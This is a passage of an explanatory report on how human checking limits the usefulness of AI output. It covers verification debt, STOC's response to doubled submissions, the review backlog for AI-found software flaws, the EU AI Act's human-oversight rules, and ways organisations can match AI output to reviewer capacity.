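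The economic argument is therefore strongest where people can't write a test in advance and must wait a long time to see whether the work succeeded. That describes the teamwork advice but not the price table. But the model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't treat the outcome as inevitable. They propose investing in better monitoring, training and liability rules so that verification can keep up.

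Training matters partly because AI may reduce the future supply of skilled reviewers. People often learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts. If AI takes over those parts, fewer juniors will gain the experience needed to check AI output later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

### Verification debt

Using work before checking it can create more checking later. *Managing Verification Debt*, a November 2026 commentary, uses "verification debt" for the validation still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt exists until someone has established that the output is correct, even if it turns out to be.

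An unchecked idea creates debt when someone bases a later claim or decision on it. Suppose the manager saves the AI system's suggestion of a group bonus and clearly marks it as unchecked. The debt begins only when the manager budgets for the bonus or designs a new pay scheme around it. If the study behind the suggestion then turns out to be irrelevant, the budget or pay scheme will need reviewing too. By then, people may also have forgotten which assumptions came from evidence and which came from the AI system.

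In the illustrative example with hour-long reviews, 34 items a day go unreviewed. If colleagues build on all of them, a five-day week leaves 170 hours of checking undone, nearly six weeks' work for the reviewer.

The commentary proposes a map of each research project that links claims to their sources, assumptions and tests, and shows who has checked what. Before an important decision, an accountable person would resolve the outstanding checks or explicitly accept the risk. Work between these "decision gates" could remain exploratory, since checking every proposition would halt research. The map takes time to maintain and can make a weak argument look authoritative. Nobody has tested whether it helps people detect errors well enough to justify the effort.

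Even a complete formal proof can leave people with some of this work. The commentary discusses OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem and what the result adds to mathematicians' understanding. A month later, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification. It has since revised or withdrawn some of them.

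### A conference with twice as many submissions

Mathematical conferences already have to deal with this increase in output. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In November 2026, it listed 1,665 for the 2027 edition.

In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organizers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. They worry about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions have grown at other conferences too, rising from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

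STOC's program committee has 99 members. If just one member handled each paper, each member would handle about 17 of 1,665 submissions, compared with eight of 800. Outside reviewers share the work, but the number of people qualified to judge a difficult proof doesn't double in a year.

The organizers limited each author to five submissions and made all submissions public, partly so that reviewers could use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. They also required an author of each paper to explain it in a video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties in 20 to 30 minutes. STOC treats papers that missed the November 16 video deadline as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665.

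The video moves some of the burden to the authors, who have to understand the work well enough to explain it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take almost 700 hours in total at 25 minutes each. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could save many hours on papers that their authors don't understand, but it could also exclude a correct and important result by a poor speaker. A clear talk also doesn't prove that a theorem is correct.

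STOC's committee has to choose the best papers as well as check them. Whether a proof is valid has a definite answer, at least in principle, but the choice among 1,665 papers depends on what the committee finds important, and AI tools can give only limited help with it. The organizers describe the policies as experiments and haven't yet shown whether the policies reduce reviewing time or improve the selection.

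### Software flaws that wait for people

Security flaws in software offer a test of whether clear criteria are enough to keep checking from becoming a bottleneck. A reviewer can often establish that a reported flaw is real by reproducing it. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search for such flaws in open-source software, and pays outside security firms to confirm many of the findings before reporting them to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on November 2:

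| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". It reported 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside review, which leaves the maintainers more of the checking to do.

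Fixing the flaws takes even longer. In May, the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to a copy on Openwall (2026), a security website. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from about 6 percent, but the number still waiting for a fix had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic later stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

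The number of fixes is uncertain too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that in September Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202 fixes while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. On either count, maintainers had fixed a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

Even when a criterion is clear, people still have to apply it thousands of times. The criteria also become less clear once a flaw is confirmed, when maintainers have to decide whether attackers could reach it, whether it falls within what the program is supposed to protect against, and how urgent it is. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity also describes the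 case of curl, a widely used program run by Daniel Stenberg, where three of five reported flaws were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw.

Maintainers then have to write and release a fix that doesn't break anything else, which is a form of integrating. The totals don't show how much of the delay comes from each step. Some reports were also recent, so maintainers had not had much time to act on them.

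Companies with paid security teams seem to be coping better. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as useful, but these examples suggest that the bottleneck depends on staff and control over the code as well as on how hard the checking is.

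### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

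- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements address several causes of poor checking, including lack of skill and the responsibility-authority double bind that Woods described. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time, maximum workload or required detection rate. An employer could appoint a well-trained person with full authority to overrule an AI system that ranks job applicants, then give that person 400 rankings a day to check. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough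 time, but the text doesn't specify how much.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because Wolfe's participants were no better at finding rare targets when they searched in pairs. A second independent review also doubles the total time spent checking.

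Most organizations don't have to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

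### Ways to match output to oversight capacity

Organizations can make each review quicker, choose more carefully what to review, or produce less. This table applies four responses to the hypothetical example of 40 items that each take an hour to review. The effects are also hypothetical.

| Response | Assumed effect | Items reviewed | Defects escaping per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 6 of 40 | 1.76 |
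| Smaller units of work | Each item takes 40 minutes to review | 9 of 40 | 1.64 |
| Stating criteria first | One hour a day on criteria cuts each review to 15 minutes | 20 of 40 | 1.20 |
| Sampling by risk | The six riskiest items contain half the defects | 6 of 40 | 1.20 |
| Limiting output | The AI system produces only what the reviewer can check | 6 of 6 | 0.06 |

**Stating criteria first** saves time in this example if spending an hour a day on them cuts each review to less than 50 minutes. This is most likely when the AI system produces many similar items that can share criteria. For a single piece of advice, writing the criteria may take longer than reading the answer. People also discover some of their criteria only by reading outputs, so a small trial batch can be a better start than a long specification.

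**Smaller units of work** let people catch a mistake before later steps depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in real use, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the reviewer has to recall the context each time, and some problems appear only when the pieces are combined, such as two bonuses that are each sensible but together cost too much.

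**Sampling by risk** means spending limited time on the items most likely to be wrong or to cause harm. How well it works depends on how well someone can predict which those are. The same paper describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A system that better indicates which answers are doubtful can save a lot of checking, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

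This kind of sampling will miss errors that don't look risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in a US food assistance program. When the simulated AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for reducing errors. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of those errors but people also carried out ordinary reviews, 25 did. Reviewing some unflagged cases was more useful than perfecting the flags, because ordinary reviews could find kinds of errors that the AI couldn't detect.

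**Limiting output** lets the fewest defects through but also gives up the most work. In the example, the AI system produces 34 fewer items a day, and 1.7 fewer defects get through. Each defect avoided therefore means 20 fewer items, 19 of them sound, so a limit makes sense if one serious defect does more harm than those 19 items do good. That may be true of discharge summaries, where a missing drug could injure a patient, but it almost certainly isn't true of slogans.

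The four responses work better together than alone. STOC's cap of five papers per author limits volume, while the video may help reviewers decide which papers need closer attention. The company that doubled its merged pull requests set its output target first and left reviewers to adapt. An organization could instead decide how thoroughly someone must review each kind of output, measure how long that takes, and produce only as much as its reviewers can handle.
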